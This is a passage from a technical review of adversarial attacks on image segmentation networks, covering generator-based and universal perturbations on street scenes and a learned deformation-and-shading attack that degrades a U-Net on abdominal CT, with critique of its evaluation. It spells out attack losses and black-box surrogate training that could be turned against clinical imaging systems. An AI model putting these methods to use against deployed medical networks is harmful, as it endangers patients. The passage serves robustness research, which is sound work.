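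Poursaeed and colleagues tested the segmentation attack on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, with 2,975 photographs for training and 500 for validation, all reduced to 1024×512 pixels. The target was FCN-8s, an early segmentation network. An FCN-8s that another group trained on the same dataset had a mean IoU of 64.8% on unaltered photographs. Under attack, Poursaeed and colleagues measured these values:

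| Largest change per pixel (grey levels out of 255) | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU, separate pattern for each image | 6.9% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Mean IoU, one pattern for all images | 12.8% | 4.0% | 2.1% |

The U-Net generator took 133 milliseconds to produce a pattern for each image, and the ResNet generator took 336. The results from Poursaeed and colleagues are strong evidence that one trained generator can make a segmentation network fail on photographs the generator has never processed. They don't show how much less damage the generator does than PGD, because PGD wasn't run on the same target.

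The method's name suggests a generative adversarial network, but the final version has no discriminator. Poursaeed and colleagues tried adding a discriminator's loss when they trained universal patterns and got worse results, though they give no figures. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, found the opposite for classifiers. Their generator, AdvGAN, minimises

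$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\,\max\big(0,\ \|G(x)\|_2 - c\big)$$

The first term rewards fooling the target, the second rewards fooling the discriminator, and the last penalises any change larger than a bound $c$. On handwritten digits, the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time with the discriminator and 91.1% without it. The two findings don't really conflict, since one concerns a single pattern applied to all photographs and the other concerns a separate change for each small digit image.

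It is also unclear whether the discriminator made AdvGAN's images more realistic. In a test by Xiao and colleagues, people who saw pairs of original and altered photographs picked the altered one as more realistic 49.4% of the time, which is about chance. But no pixel in those photographs had changed by more than 0.01 of the brightness range, and a change that small would be hard to see whatever method produced it.

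The fooling loss used by Poursaeed and colleagues does not reward a natural appearance. The image stays plausible because the scaling step keeps the pattern faint, as the limit does in PGD. A version trained on CT would add faint noise without moving the organs, so we can infer little about realistic anatomy from the use of a learned generator alone.

### One pattern for every image

A universal perturbation solves a simpler version of the generator's problem, in which the change is the same for all images:

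$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[C\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Making a single pattern to use on every image doesn't require a generator. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, adjusted the pattern directly, taking 60 gradient steps and averaging each gradient over the training images. It was somewhat surprising that such a pattern exists, because it has to work for every label in every photograph, and neighbouring labels depend on largely the same input pixels, so an attacker can't choose the change for each label separately.

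Metzen and colleagues first tried to make FCN-8s output the label map of one particular street, whatever the photograph showed. Poursaeed and colleagues later used the same target map. For their universal version, they fed one fixed random pattern through a generator and trained the generator until its output fooled the target on most images. The success rate is the share of pixels that received the attacker's label:

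| Largest change per pixel (grey levels) | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metzen and colleagues, one pattern | 80.3% | 91.0% | 96.3% |
| Poursaeed and colleagues, one pattern | 79.5% | 92.1% | 97.2% |
| Poursaeed and colleagues, separate patterns | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.2% |

The generator hardly improved on direct optimisation when both had to produce a single pattern. Letting the pattern depend on the image did help, especially under the tightest limit.

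Metzen and colleagues also tried to hide pedestrians while leaving all other labels unchanged. Their target label map gave each pedestrian pixel the label of the nearest non-pedestrian pixel. Pedestrians cover few pixels, so they contribute little to a loss averaged over the whole image, and the first attempt hid only 41% of pedestrian pixels. When they gave pedestrian pixels almost all the weight in the loss, the pattern hid 92%, but the share of other pixels that kept their labels fell from 96% to 86%. Separate searches on each image achieved both aims almost perfectly. An attack on a small lesion would probably face the same difficulty, since a lesion of 400 pixels makes up only 0.15% of a 512×512 slice.

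Universal attacks on segmentation have been studied less than those on classifiers. *PB-UAP* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) still describes the research as limited.

### Changing some outlines and leaving the rest

Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021), in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, also hid pedestrians, but with a generator that produces a separate pattern for each image. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who attacked abdominal CT.) They gave the generator a second output, which has to predict the correct labels of the original photograph. They reasoned that a network must locate objects in order to change some labels and spare others. Their results on Cityscapes support this, since the generator changed 74.7% of the targeted pixels as intended with the second output and 62.9% without it.

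They tested three kinds of false output against FCN-8s, with changes of at most 10 grey levels:

| Attack on Cityscapes | Targeted pixels changed as intended | Other pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Make people vanish into the background | 74.7% | 91.4% |
| Add people who aren't there | 91.3% | 92.8% |
| Remove people and add them elsewhere | 67.7% | 88.7% |

If the attack worked cleanly, a radiotherapy reviewer could easily miss outputs of this kind, because every remaining outline would look normal. But "stealthy" overstates these results. Preserving 91.4% of the other labels in a 1024×512 image still leaves roughly 45,000 of them wrong, and Chen, Wang and Crandall note that fragments of the removed people remain.

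### Speed and access

Training a network to predict the solutions to many similar problems is a general technique, which *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) calls amortised optimisation because it spreads the computation over all the problems. In one example, the encoder of a variational autoencoder took 0.4 milliseconds to match the quality of a solution that took 8 seconds to compute from scratch. But Amos also warns that training such a network often takes more computation than solving the original problems. If training took ten hours and a search took ten seconds per scan, a generator that needed 0.3 seconds per scan would save time only after about 3,700 scans, so someone who wants to alter one patient's scan has little reason to train one.

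The time saved also depends on which attack the generator replaces. Xiao and colleagues report that AdvGAN took less than 0.01 seconds for 1,000 images, compared with more than three hours for an iterative search but only 0.06 seconds for single-step FGSM.

Perhaps the more important difference is how long the attacker needs access to the target network. PGD needs the target's gradients for every image, whereas a generator, once trained, runs without the target. Xiao and colleagues call this setting "semi-whitebox". An attacker who had the weights for long enough to train a generator could keep altering scans after losing access, at least until the vendor updated the network.

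An attacker without access to the target's weights can train a copy on the target's outputs. Xiao and colleagues compared two ways to do this with classifiers. When they trained the copy on ordinary images and then trained AdvGAN against it, the attack fooled one digit classifier 30.7% of the time. When they instead alternated between training AdvGAN and retraining the copy on the target's outputs for AdvGAN's latest images, success rose to 93.4%. For a classifier of small colour photographs, it rose from 10.3% to 78.5%. This makes sense, because the copy has to match the target on altered images, and it learns little about those from ordinary images.

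Evidence on whether attacks transfer between segmentation networks is mixed. *SegTrans* (2025) argues that changes made on one network work poorly on others because each label depends heavily on context, which ties the attack closely to one network's features. Metzen and colleagues' universal pattern, made on FCN-8s, did cut the IoU of another network, PSPNet, from 75.8% to 8.8%. But PSPNet's output overlapped the attacker's chosen map by only 9.5%, so the pattern caused errors but not the ones the attacker wanted. Chen, Wang and Crandall report little drop in success when they swapped two target networks, but both were versions of the same design, and the reported success rate combines changed and preserved labels.

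Searches over latent codes can also work without gradients. The method in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017) needs only the classifier's predictions. It finds the code of a given image and tries random codes nearby, widening the search until the prediction changes. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) applies the same general idea to StyleGAN2, a generator of high-resolution images. This kind of search is easier with a short code than with a whole image because there are far fewer numbers to vary.

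### Label validity

A score against a reference outline is fair only if that outline is still correct for the altered image, a property called label validity. Let $o(x')$ be the outline that a careful expert would draw on the altered image $x'$, and $y$ the reference for the original. A study usually reports the first of these scores, while the network's real accuracy on the altered image is the second:

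$$\text{Dice}\big(f(x'),\,y\big) \qquad\qquad \text{Dice}\big(f(x'),\,o(x')\big)$$

The two agree when $o(x') = y$. A norm limit roughly ensures this for faint noise. If two regions differ in brightness by $c$ and no pixel can change by more than $\epsilon$, the regions still differ by at least $c-2\epsilon$. With a limit of 10 grey levels, a kidney 40 levels brighter than the surrounding fat stays at least 20 levels brighter, so its edge is still visible in the same place.

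A lesion only 15 levels darker than the liver around it has no such protection, because the attack could erase the boundary by brightening the lesion 7.5 levels and darkening the liver 7.5. A network that then outlined no lesion would get a Dice score of 0 for a reasonable reading of the image. The attack could harm the patient, who still has the lesion. But a radiologist looking at the altered scan would miss it too, so this is a different problem from a network missing a lesion that a radiologist can see.

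The opposite error is also possible. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies changes within a norm limit that alter an image's correct label but not the classifier's answer. In the liver example, a network that still outlined the erased lesion would get a perfect score against the old reference.

Deformation invalidates labels more easily. If an attack moves a kidney and the network outlines it exactly in its new position, the score against the old outline still drops. Applying the same deformation to the reference outline corrects the score, provided the deformed anatomy still makes sense. Ronneberger and colleagues did the same with their training images. A scan synthesised from a latent code is harder to score because it has no earlier outline. An expert must draw one, or the generator must supply labels with the image, and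 those labels may be wrong.

Song, Kushman and colleagues had five crowd workers check whether each generated image showed the intended digit, and in one experiment the majority rejected 11% to 13% of the images. This step is much more tempting to skip in medicine, because checking a pancreas outline takes a specialist, while almost anyone can check a digit.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

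Under the same norm limit, and with perfect optimisation, the three ways of producing pixel changes have a fixed order:

$$\underbrace{\max_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[C(f(x+\delta),y)\big]}_{\text{one pattern for all}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\max_{G}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[C(f(x+G(x)),y)\big]}_{\text{trained generator}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta}\,C(f(x+\delta),y)\Big]}_{\text{separate search}}$$

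A generator can output the same pattern for every image, so it can do at least as much damage as a universal perturbation. A separate search for each image can do at least as much damage as the generator, because it can choose the generator's pattern or a more damaging one. The damage a generator causes is therefore a lower bound on the possible damage. If a network's Dice score falls to 0.85 under a generated attack, its worst-case score is at most 0.85 and could be close to zero.

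Amos uses the term "amortisation gap" for how far a generator falls short of a separate search. He notes that networks trained to predict solutions usually can't match the accuracy of standard solvers, and that they work best when a solution has hundreds or thousands of numbers. An attack pattern for a 1024×512 colour photograph has about 1.6 million numbers. Generated attacks probably still succeed because a great many patterns are damaging enough, and an attacker doesn't need the most damaging one.

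Chen, Wang and Crandall show how much the result can depend on the generator. They attacked the same FCN-8s on Cityscapes with four generators of different sizes and measured the share of pedestrian pixels that vanished:

| Size of the generator, relative to the target | Targeted pixels changed |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 60.6% |
| 1% | 64.5% |
| 4% | 74.7% |
| 197% | 96.3% |

The largest generator also had a different architecture, so size may not fully explain the last jump. Still, a team that tried only the smallest generator might have concluded that about 40% of the pixels resisted attack, when nearly all of them were vulnerable.

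Even direct searches can make a network look much more robust than it is. Halmosi and colleagues tested a street-scene network that its developers had trained on attacks to make it resistant, and they limited every attack to 8 grey levels. The network's IoU, averaged image by image, was 49.6% on clean photographs and 45.3% under DAG with a small step size. It fell to 0.6% under a different attack, and to 0.02% when they took the worst result of ten attacks for each photograph. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) recommends combining several attacks, because their strengths differ. A generator can also fail because it had too little training or because the scans are unlike those it trained on.

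Only a mathematical proof can put an upper bound on the damage an attack can do, and the bound holds only for the kinds of change the proof assumes. Song, Kushman and colleagues attacked a digit classifier with a proof that, for 94.2% of test images, no change of up to 0.1 per pixel could cause an error. Their generated digits still fooled it because they were new images, which the proof didn't cover.

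## The abdominal CT experiment: learned deformations and shadows against a U-Net

The attack generators for street scenes add a faint pattern to each photograph and leave every object in place. Chen and colleagues trained a generator to bend the anatomy in an abdominal CT slice and make some areas gradually darker or brighter. A tight limit on pixel values would rule out both changes. The attack lowered a U-Net's Dice score for the liver from 94.71% to 11.19%. Some of this drop may not be due to U-Net errors, because bending the anatomy can make the reference outlines wrong.

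### The argument for anatomical changes

Chen and colleagues presented the work at a 2019 workshop on synthesis in medical imaging. They objected that earlier attacks on segmentation networks required the attacker to specify a false result beforehand, such as a street without pedestrians or, in DAG, a set of random wrong labels. They also objected that the altered images tended to contain "pure noise that has no semantic meaning", which made them a poor model of what can go wrong in a hospital.

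Organs differ in shape and position from patient to patient. In 2018 Chen, Bentley and colleagues wrote in *DRINet for Medical Image Segmentation* that abdominal organs are hard to outline mainly because they deform and move, and because the contrast between them is often poor. The attack exploits both difficulties. Chen and colleagues argue that any segmentation network can fail on a pose or shape that was missing from its training scans. They compare the brightness changes to a bias field, a smooth shading across an image. Bias fields are mainly a problem in MRI, where uneven magnetic fields cause them, but CT has shading artefacts too.

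This is a good reason not to use noise attacks to predict ordinary failures. It is a weaker reason to dismiss noise as a security threat, because an attacker only needs a change that nobody notices, even one with no clinical meaning. The argument also depends on the generated deformations resembling real differences between patients, which nobody tested.

### Building the attacked slice

The generator has one encoder and two decoders. Given a slice $x$, it works like this:

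1. The encoder computes means and spreads for two latent codes, $z_D$ and $z_V$, and the program draws both codes at random, as in a variational autoencoder.
2. One decoder turns $z_D$ into a deformation field $D$, with a horizontal and a vertical displacement for every pixel. The other turns $z_V$ into an intensity field $V$, with one brightness change for every pixel. The decoders have the same architecture but separate weights.
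3. The program warps the slice according to $D$ and adds $V$:

$$x' = \text{warp}(x, D) + V$$

Displacements are rarely whole numbers of pixels. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), a paper on attacking classifiers with deformations, describes a common way to handle fractional displacements. Each pixel in the new image takes its value from some location in the old one. If that location falls between pixels, the program averages the four nearest, giving closer ones more weight. A location 0.3 pixels to the right of a pixel's centre takes 70% of its value from that pixel and 30% from the next. Because the result changes gradually with the displacement, gradients can pass back through the warp and train the generator.

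Chen and colleagues combined this design with a discriminator, partly to avoid the absurd images that adversarial networks sometimes produce, such as a dog with two heads. The generated images largely avoid the blur of ordinary autoencoders because the decoders output only the two fields, and the fine texture comes from the original slice.

However, the published loss omits the variational autoencoder's penalty on codes that drift from a standard normal distribution, and nothing else in it directly stops the codes' spreads from shrinking towards zero. If they shrank, every random draw would give nearly the same attack. Chen and colleagues say that sampling the codes can produce several attacks on one scan, but they don't measure how much the samples differ.

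### The loss, term by term

Training minimises the sum of four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{d(x) - d(x')}_{\text{realism}} + \underbrace{(\xi - H)^2}_{\text{damage}} + \underbrace{0.1\,\|D\|_2^2 + 0.01\,\|V\|_2^2}_{\text{size of the changes}}$$

In the first term, $d$ is the score from a Wasserstein discriminator. The generator has no influence on $d(x)$, so it can lower this term only by raising $d(x')$, the score of its own output. The discriminator scores each slice by itself, so an output could score well by resembling real CT slices in general, even if the liver had been bent into the shape of another patient's. Chen and colleagues mention neither weight clipping nor a gradient penalty, so it is unclear how they limited the discriminator's slope, as the Wasserstein method requires.

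The damage term compares the U-Net's output before and after the attack. Let $s_{i,c}$ be the probability that the U-Net gives to class $c$ at pixel $i$ of the original slice, and $s'_{i,c}$ the probability at the same position in the attacked slice. Each pixel contributes a masked cross-entropy:

$$h_i = -\,m_i \sum_{c} s_{i,c}\,\log s'_{i,c} \qquad\text{with}\qquad m_i = \sum_{c\,\neq\,\text{background}} s_{i,c}$$

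The mask $m_i$ is the probability that the pixel belongs to any organ. It is close to 1 inside the outlines that the U-Net draws on the original slice and close to 0 elsewhere. If the U-Net was certain before the attack that a pixel showed liver, $h_i$ is minus the logarithm of the liver probability after the attack. $H$ combines these values over the slice. Chen and colleagues don't state how, but an average over organ pixels is a natural reading, and the examples below use it.

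The hyper-parameter $\xi$ is the level of cross-entropy that the generator should reach. With $\xi = 2$, the damage term is 0.64 whether $H$ is 1.2 or 2.8, but training pushes the generator to do more damage in the first case and less in the second. Poursaeed and colleagues' fooling loss, by contrast, always rewards more damage. Chen and colleagues explain that at $\xi = 0$ both fields would shrink towards nothing. At a very high $\xi$, the changes would be so large that the generator could hardly fool the discriminator, and training would probably collapse.

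The last two terms penalise the squared size of the displacements and of the brightness changes. Chen and colleagues gave displacements ten times the weight, but the two fields have different units, so this doesn't mean they restricted deformation more tightly.

### Why the attacker needs no target mask

The attack uses the U-Net's own output on the original slice as its reference, so it doesn't need the wrong labels that DAG and the Adaptive Segmentation Mask Attack require. Any departure from that output raises $H$, regardless of the organ affected or the wrong label assigned. The generator can therefore concentrate on the organs where a given amount of bending or shading changes the output most. The attacker doesn't need an expert's outlines either, but training requires gradients through the U-Net, so the attack is white-box.

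The mask also determines which errors the loss counts. If the attack makes the U-Net label a patch of fat as liver, the error adds almost nothing to $H$, because the U-Net labeled that patch as background on the original slice and its mask value is near zero. The loss mainly rewards making organs disappear or exchange labels, and false organ tissue appears only as a side effect. Organ tissue that the U-Net had already missed on the original slice doesn't count either. This is a considerable share of the pancreas, since the U-Net in the DRINet comparison found only 74.89% of it on unaltered scans.

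This kind of attack may produce outlines with errors that are easy to catch. A radiotherapy reviewer would be unlikely to accept a liver outline with a Dice score of 11%, and nothing in the loss favors less conspicuous errors.

### Scans, target and results

Chen and colleagues used abdominal CT scans of 150 people, in which experts had outlined the pancreas, kidneys, liver and spleen. They randomly assigned 60 people to training, 15 to validation and 75 to testing. They rescaled the brightness values in each person's images to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. They attacked a standard U-Net that processed single slices, because whole volumes didn't fit in their graphics processor's memory.

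They refer to the DRINet paper for training details. In that paper, Chen and colleagues cut random 128×128-pixel patches from the slices for training and tested the network on whole slices. They describe no elastic deformations like those Ronneberger and colleagues used to train the original U-Net. A U-Net trained with such deformations might resist this attack better.

These are the Dice scores, in percent, for six values of $\xi$. The second row marks the 30% fall that counts as success, and the last column gives $p$, the average change in brightness per pixel:

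| | Pancreas | Kidneys | Liver | Spleen | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80.07 | 94.74 | 94.71 | 94.76 | – |
| Threshold for success | 56.05 | 66.32 | 66.30 | 66.33 | – |
| $\xi = 0.5$ | 74.77 | 93.88 | 89.81 | 81.87 | 0.061 |
| $\xi = 1.0$ | 70.66 | 90.06 | 59.51 | 37.12 | 0.060 |
| $\xi = 1.5$ | 64.25 | 66.97 | 26.45 | 35.81 | 0.075 |
| $\xi = 2.0$ | 53.59 | 60.07 | 11.19 | 17.21 | 0.074 |
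| $\xi = 2.5$ | 40.57 | 45.47 | 9.16 | 17.60 | 0.084 |
| $\xi = 3.0$ | 31.49 | 43.43 | 5.82 | 26.58 | 0.085 |

The attack passed the threshold for the liver and spleen at $\xi = 1.0$. At 1.5 it missed the threshold for the kidneys by less than one point, and at 2.0 it passed the threshold for all four organs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the pancreas and kidneys are harder to attack.

Size may explain part of this. The liver is by far the largest of the four organs, so it supplies most of the pixels in $H$ and most of the gradient that trains the generator. A generator could reach $\xi$ by ruining the segmentation of the liver while barely changing that of the pancreas. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the spleen fell almost as far as the liver and is usually smaller than the two kidneys together. Chen and colleagues don't report which wrong labels the pixels received,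 and a count of these would help.

Raising $\xi$ from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered the liver score by another 30 points, yet $p$ stayed practically the same. Since the changes were no larger on average, the extra damage must have come from changes of a different kind or in different places. Xie and colleagues' test with shuffled pixel changes supported the same conclusion.

### What the value of xi controls

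The abstract states that the attack lowers Dice scores by "a pre-specified amount". That is too strong, because $\xi$ specifies a cross-entropy and many different Dice scores are compatible with the same cross-entropy. Take an organ that the U-Net outlined perfectly and with full certainty, and suppose that the attack creates no false organ pixels elsewhere. All three of these attacks reach $H = 2$:

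| How the damage is spread | Probability of the correct label at damaged pixels | Dice after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All pixels at 2 | 0.135 | 0 |
| Half the pixels at 4, the rest at 0 | 0.018 | 0.67 |
| One fifth at 10, the rest at 0 | 0.00005 | 0.89 |

In the first row, every label has to change because the other four classes share a probability of 0.865, so at least one of them gets 0.216 or more and exceeds the correct label. In the last row, the U-Net assigns extremely high probabilities to its wrong labels but mislabels only a fifth of the organ.

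The results vary just as much between organs. At $\xi = 2.0$ the relative fall was 33% for the pancreas, 37% for the kidneys, 82% for the spleen and 88% for the liver. A higher $\xi$ doesn't guarantee more damage to every organ, as the spleen's score rose from 17.60 to 26.58 between the last two settings. $\xi$ is a rough control for the overall strength of the attack, and a user has to try several values to see what each one does. Setting the fall for each organ directly would have required a loss that contains the Dice scores. Differentiable versions of the Dice score exist, and many groups train segmentation networks with them.

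### Deformation and shading, separately and together

Chen and colleagues also tested each kind of change alone at $\xi = 2.0$. Deformation alone left Dice scores of 70.46 for the pancreas, 82.04 for the kidneys, 75.06 for the liver and 70.47 for the spleen. Intensity changes alone left 68.15, 88.25, 50.05 and 46.94. Subtracting these from the scores without an attack gives the loss in percentage points:

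| | Deformation only | Intensity only | Sum of the two | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreas | 9.6 | 11.9 | 21.5 | 26.5 |
| Kidneys | 12.7 | 6.5 | 19.2 | 34.7 |
| Liver | 19.7 | 44.7 | 64.3 | 83.5 |
| Spleen | 24.3 | 47.8 | 72.1 | 77.6 |

For all four organs, the combined attack did more damage than the two separate attacks added together. The effect was clearest for the kidneys, where the combined loss was 1.8 times the sum. A plausible explanation is that a pixel's label changes only when another class scores higher. Suppose the liver score at some pixel exceeds the background score by 3. If bending and shading each reduce this lead by 2, neither changes the label alone, but together they do.

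The two kinds of change also worked well together in experiments on classifiers. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, combined small rotations and shifts with pixel-wise perturbations and found that their effects accumulate. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) adds a spatial distortion to a universal noise pattern. The combination fooled image classifiers at least about as well as noise alone, with a smaller L2 distance from the original images.

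The size of the extra effect in the CT experiment is less certain. Chen and colleagues don't say whether they trained a new generator for each separate test or switched off one half of the full generator. If they switched off one half, the other would do worse alone because the two were trained together. A generator trained from the start to use only intensity changes might lower the liver score by more than 44.7 points, which would shrink the gap between the sum of the separate losses and the combined loss.

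Chen and colleagues infer that the U-Net is more sensitive to intensity changes than to deformation, except in the kidneys. They think this is because organs already vary in pose across the training slices, whereas shadows and artefacts are unfamiliar. They may well be right, but the comparison is unfair because displacements and brightness changes have no common unit, the two penalties had different weights, and the two attacks were not matched for how noticeable they were.

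Deformation may also be harder to optimise. Engstrom and colleagues found that following the gradient did not reliably find the most damaging rotation or shift, because the loss has many local peaks where the search gets stuck. Trying a grid of rotations and shifts worked much better and cut one classifier's accuracy on small colour photographs from 93% to 3%. The CT generator also learns from gradients, so it may have missed more damaging deformations.

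These results are also in some tension with the argument for anatomical changes. Differences in organ shape were the main reason to expect clinically meaningful failures, but deformation alone didn't reach the success threshold for any organ. The intensity field caused most of the damage to the liver and spleen segmentations, and it is much less clear what that field corresponds to in real CT scans.

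### A small field can still be rough

The penalties on $\|D\|_2^2$ and $\|V\|_2^2$ limit only the size of a field, although Chen and colleagues state that they ensure smoothness. On a 512×512 slice, moving every pixel one place to the right hardly changes the picture, while moving alternate columns one place left and one place right badly distorts it. Both deformations have $\|D\|_2^2 = 262{,}144$, so they receive the same penalty.

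A smoothness penalty has to compare neighbouring pixels. Xiao and colleagues used

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} = \sum_{i}\;\sum_{j\,\text{next to}\,i} \|D_i - D_j\|_2$$

which is zero for the uniform shift and very large for the alternating one. *AutoFFS* (2026), a method for planning facial feminisation surgery, deforms a scan until a group of classifiers assigns it to a chosen class. One of its penalties is on bending energy, the average squared second derivative of the displacement. It is zero for any uniform shift, rotation or stretch and rises where the displacement changes unevenly. *AutoFFS* credits this penalty to earlier work by Rueckert, who is also the last author of the CT attack. *Enhancing MR Image Segmentation with Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2021) smooths its deformations with a Gaussian filter, and objects that deformation fields from a generator like the one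 in the CT attack may not be invertible.

The CT fields may still have been smooth. Decoders that enlarge a coarse grid tend to produce gradual changes, and a discriminator would probably give shredded texture a low score. Chen and colleagues describe the fields in their example images as smooth, but they don't report measuring smoothness.

### Did the U-Net fail, or did the organ move?

Chen and colleagues computed the Dice scores against the experts' outlines but don't say whether they warped those outlines along with the scans. If they didn't, the outlines no longer matched the warped scans, and part of each drop in Dice score may come from the shifted anatomy rather than from errors by the U-Net.

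A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Take a square organ of 20×20 pixels, move it 2 pixels to the right, and suppose the network outlines it perfectly in its new place. The new outline overlaps the old one in 18×20 = 360 pixels, so the score against the old outline is

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2 \times 360}{400 + 400} = 0.90$$

The network made no mistake and still lost ten points. In general, a square of width $w$ that moves sideways by $k$ pixels scores $1 - k/w$:

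| Width of the organ | Moved 2 pixels | Moved 5 pixels | Moved 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 60 pixels | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 200 pixels | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The published equations make clear that the training loss has the same weakness. $H$ compares the U-Net's outputs on the attacked and original slices pixel by pixel, without warping the original output. If the generator moves a kidney and the U-Net segments it exactly in its new position, the labels along both edges change and $H$ rises. The generator can therefore make progress towards $\xi$ without fooling the U-Net. The discriminator does little to prevent this, since a kidney a few pixels further to the right still looks real.

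Other groups that generate deformations have handled this explicitly. *Semi-Supervised and Task-Driven Data Augmentation* (Chaitanya, Karani and colleagues, 2019) also trains one generator for deformation fields and one for additive intensity fields, to create extra training images of the heart. It warps the labels with the image when deforming it, and leaves them unchanged when altering only its brightness. *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to deform general images to challenge SAM2, and applies the same displacements to the reference mask. An attack can also avoid the problem by using a mask that holds the organ's border fixed.

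Movement could explain more of the CT result for the pancreas than for the liver. On a slice, the pancreas is often only about 20 pixels thick, so a 2-pixel movement would account for the entire 9.6 points it lost under deformation alone. A liver 200 pixels wide would have to move about 39 pixels to lose 19.7 points this way, which seems too far for a change that is supposed to escape notice. The liver's loss under deformation is therefore probably mostly real, but the pancreas result may not reflect the U-Net's performance at all.

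The intensity-only results are the most reliable because they don't depend on whether the outlines were warped in the other tests. Adding brightness doesn't move the organs, so the original outlines remain correct. If the intensity field is smooth, the organs' edges also stay visible, because brightness changes by nearly the same amount on both sides. Shading alone made the U-Net fail badly on two of the four organs. The liver's score fell by 47% of its original value and the spleen's by 50%, both well past the threshold for a successful attack, while the pancreas's score fell by only 15% and the kidneys' by 7%.

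The result for the combined attack on the liver and spleen is also fairly convincing. Suppose the U-Net perfectly outlined every liver moved by deformation alone, so that all the measured damage was an artefact. Those outlines would score about 75 against the old reference. The combined attack lowered the score to 11, so the U-Net must have made large errors of its own, unless that attack used much larger deformations. Chen and colleagues don't report how far either attack moved the organs.

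Success on all four organs at $\xi = 2.0$ is a weaker claim. The pancreas passed the threshold by only 2.5 points, a margin that a half-pixel shift would produce if the pancreas is 20 pixels thick. The kidneys passed by 6.3 points, which corresponds to a shift of about 4 pixels for a kidney 60 pixels wide. At $\xi = 3.0$ the margins are 25 and 23 points, so movement is a less likely explanation. However, the higher $\xi$ may have produced larger deformations.

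### How noticeable were the changes?

Chen and colleagues measured how noticeable an attack is with the perceptibility $p$, the mean absolute change per pixel:

$$p = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i} |x'_i - x_i|$$

Here $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the image. Because of the rescaling, $p$ is in standard deviations of brightness, so the value of 0.074 at $\xi = 2.0$ means that the average pixel changed by about 7% of one standard deviation. This can't be compared directly with the limits in pixel-wise attacks, which are on a scale from 0 to 1. Concentrated changes also can't be seen in an average. For example, $p$ would still be 0.074 if a dark patch changed the pixels in a tenth of the slice by 0.74 and the rest stayed the same.

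For deformations, $p$ can be misleading in both directions. If the 20×20 organ again moves by 2 pixels, but on a plain background that differs from it by one standard deviation, only 80 pixels change. In a 512×512 slice, $p$ is then 0.0003, about 240 times smaller than the value at $\xi = 2.0$. An organ could therefore bend into an impossible shape with little effect on $p$.

Nobody would notice if an entire slice shifted by one pixel, but every pixel would receive its neighbour's noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and is independent from pixel to pixel, $p$ is about 0.11, more than any value that Chen and colleagues report. Xiao and colleagues make the same objection to the L2 distance, which is also large for a one-pixel shift.

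A better test would ask radiologists to pick out the attacked scans. Chen and colleagues instead relied on $p$ and their own impression of the images. Their generator also attacks each slice separately, and the loss doesn't keep the deformations and shadows consistent between neighbouring slices. A radiologist scrolling through the scan might therefore see organs jump and shadows flicker, even if every slice looked normal on its own.

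This matters because Chen and colleagues propose using the attack to check whether a network is robust. They reason that if the generator produces reasonable and realistic images that fool a network, the network is not robust enough. That conclusion depends on the images being realistic, and there is little evidence that they are.

### Missing comparisons

Chen and colleagues state in the abstract that the method can attack different segmentation networks, but they report results for only one U-Net. They could have attacked a second network, since the DRINet comparison included two others trained on scans from the same collection, and one of these was more accurate than the U-Net on all four organs. They also didn't test whether images made for the U-Net fool another network. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (2024) covers four datasets of 3D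 scans and both white-box and black-box attacks, using methods that change either pixels or frequencies.

The experiment also doesn't compare the generator's damage with that of a pixel-wise attack, such as PGD, on the same U-Net. A test with random deformations and random shadows of the same size would be even more useful. If random shadows also halved the liver's score, the U-Net would have a serious problem with ordinary image quality, and the trained generator would add little. If they did almost nothing, the intensity results would be weaker evidence about everyday scans, because they would depend on a deliberate search.

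The scores also come without any measure of spread, which is common in the field. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) examined 221 segmentation papers from MICCAI 2023, a major conference on medical image computing, and found that 54.8% reported no variability and only one paper gave confidence intervals. According to *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (2025), only five segmentation papers from that conference reported a standard deviation on an independent test set.

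The missing spread hardly matters for the liver. Dice scores can't be negative, so with an average of 11.19, at most 17% of them can reach the threshold of 66.30. It matters more for the pancreas, where the average of 53.59 is so close to the threshold of 56.05 that the attack could have failed on more than half of the test scans and still counted as a success.

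## Attacks that search inside a pretrained image generator

Chen and colleagues trained their generator against the U-Net from the start. Other attacks search the inputs of a frozen generator that was trained only to make realistic images. The best-documented medical attacks of this kind target a lung nodule detector and classifiers of chest X-rays and breast ultrasound. The most similar attacks on segmentation networks use photographs and laser scans of streets.

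### Segmentation networks outside medicine

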